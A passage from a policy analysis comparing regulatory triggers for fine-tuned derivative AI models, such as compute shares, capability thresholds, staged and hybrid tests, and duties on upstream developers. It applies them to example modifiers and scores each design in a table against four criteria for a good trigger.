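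Every design that takes the modified model's abilities or purpose into account covers the security firm. The one-third rule does not cover it because the firm used only 0.15% of the compute needed to reach the threshold, and the company-based rule does not because the firm is small. If only the upstream developer had duties, the result would depend on the margin the developer left for later gains. With a 10-point margin, the developer could have released the original model, since 45% plus 10 points is below 60%. A 15-point margin would have blocked the release, which would also have prevented the hobbyist's and the start-up's harmless projects.

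The hobbyist has to pay for a test only under the compute filter, which selects the derivative because the original model was large. If the original model had scored 65%, the fixed level would cover the hobbyist too, but the relative trigger still would not.

The answers would also change if the hobbyist's training had weakened the model's refusals. The staged test covers only people who knowingly altered the safeguards or had some other reason for concern, so it would not cover an accident. A consequence scan might reveal the problem if the hobbyist thought to check for it. The weakened refusals would not affect either capability trigger, because the model's cyber skill would be the same. If the hobbyist had removed the refusals on purpose, the staged test would apply, and so would the hybrid test if the hobbyist released the model commercially.

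None of the designs would make the unknown person do anything before causing harm. Several would in practice treat the security firm more harshly, since it would pay about $20,000 for a model that the unknown person could build without paying for any assessment. A legal duty that the person ignored could still support a penalty if investigators later identified them. Only rules for the original developer, as an upstream developer or as a large company, could affect the unknown person in advance, by preventing the original model's release, which would also keep the model from everyone else.

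### Scores on the four tests

Williams and colleagues' four tests of a good trigger give the following results for modifiers.

| Design | Good proxy for risk | Easy to measure | Difficult to game | Not overly inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third compute rule | Poor | Good | Fair | Good |
| Fixed capability level | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Gain over the original | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good |
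| Staged test | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Hybrid legal test | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Compute filter, then tests | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Large companies only | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Upstream developer only | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |

The staged and hybrid tests are the best proxies for risk because they cover weakened safeguards as well as added skill, but both rely heavily on modifiers to judge their own work. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing earlier AI policy in New York, that a rule may fail if only the people it regulates decide whether it covers them. The staged test is somewhat harder to game because outsiders can check some of the warning signs, such as a published benchmark score or a statement from the upstream developer, while a consequence scan is mostly the modifier's own opinion.

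The company-based rule is simple and hard to evade. If a large developer divided its spending among subsidiaries, regulators could treat them as one company, as banking law already does with firms under common control. The rule works poorly here only because a modifier's budget is a poor guide to how dangerous the derivative model is.

Upstream rules burden few modifiers directly, but they could leave many without a model to modify. The rules are fairly hard to game, but a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to underestimate what later fine-tuning could add.
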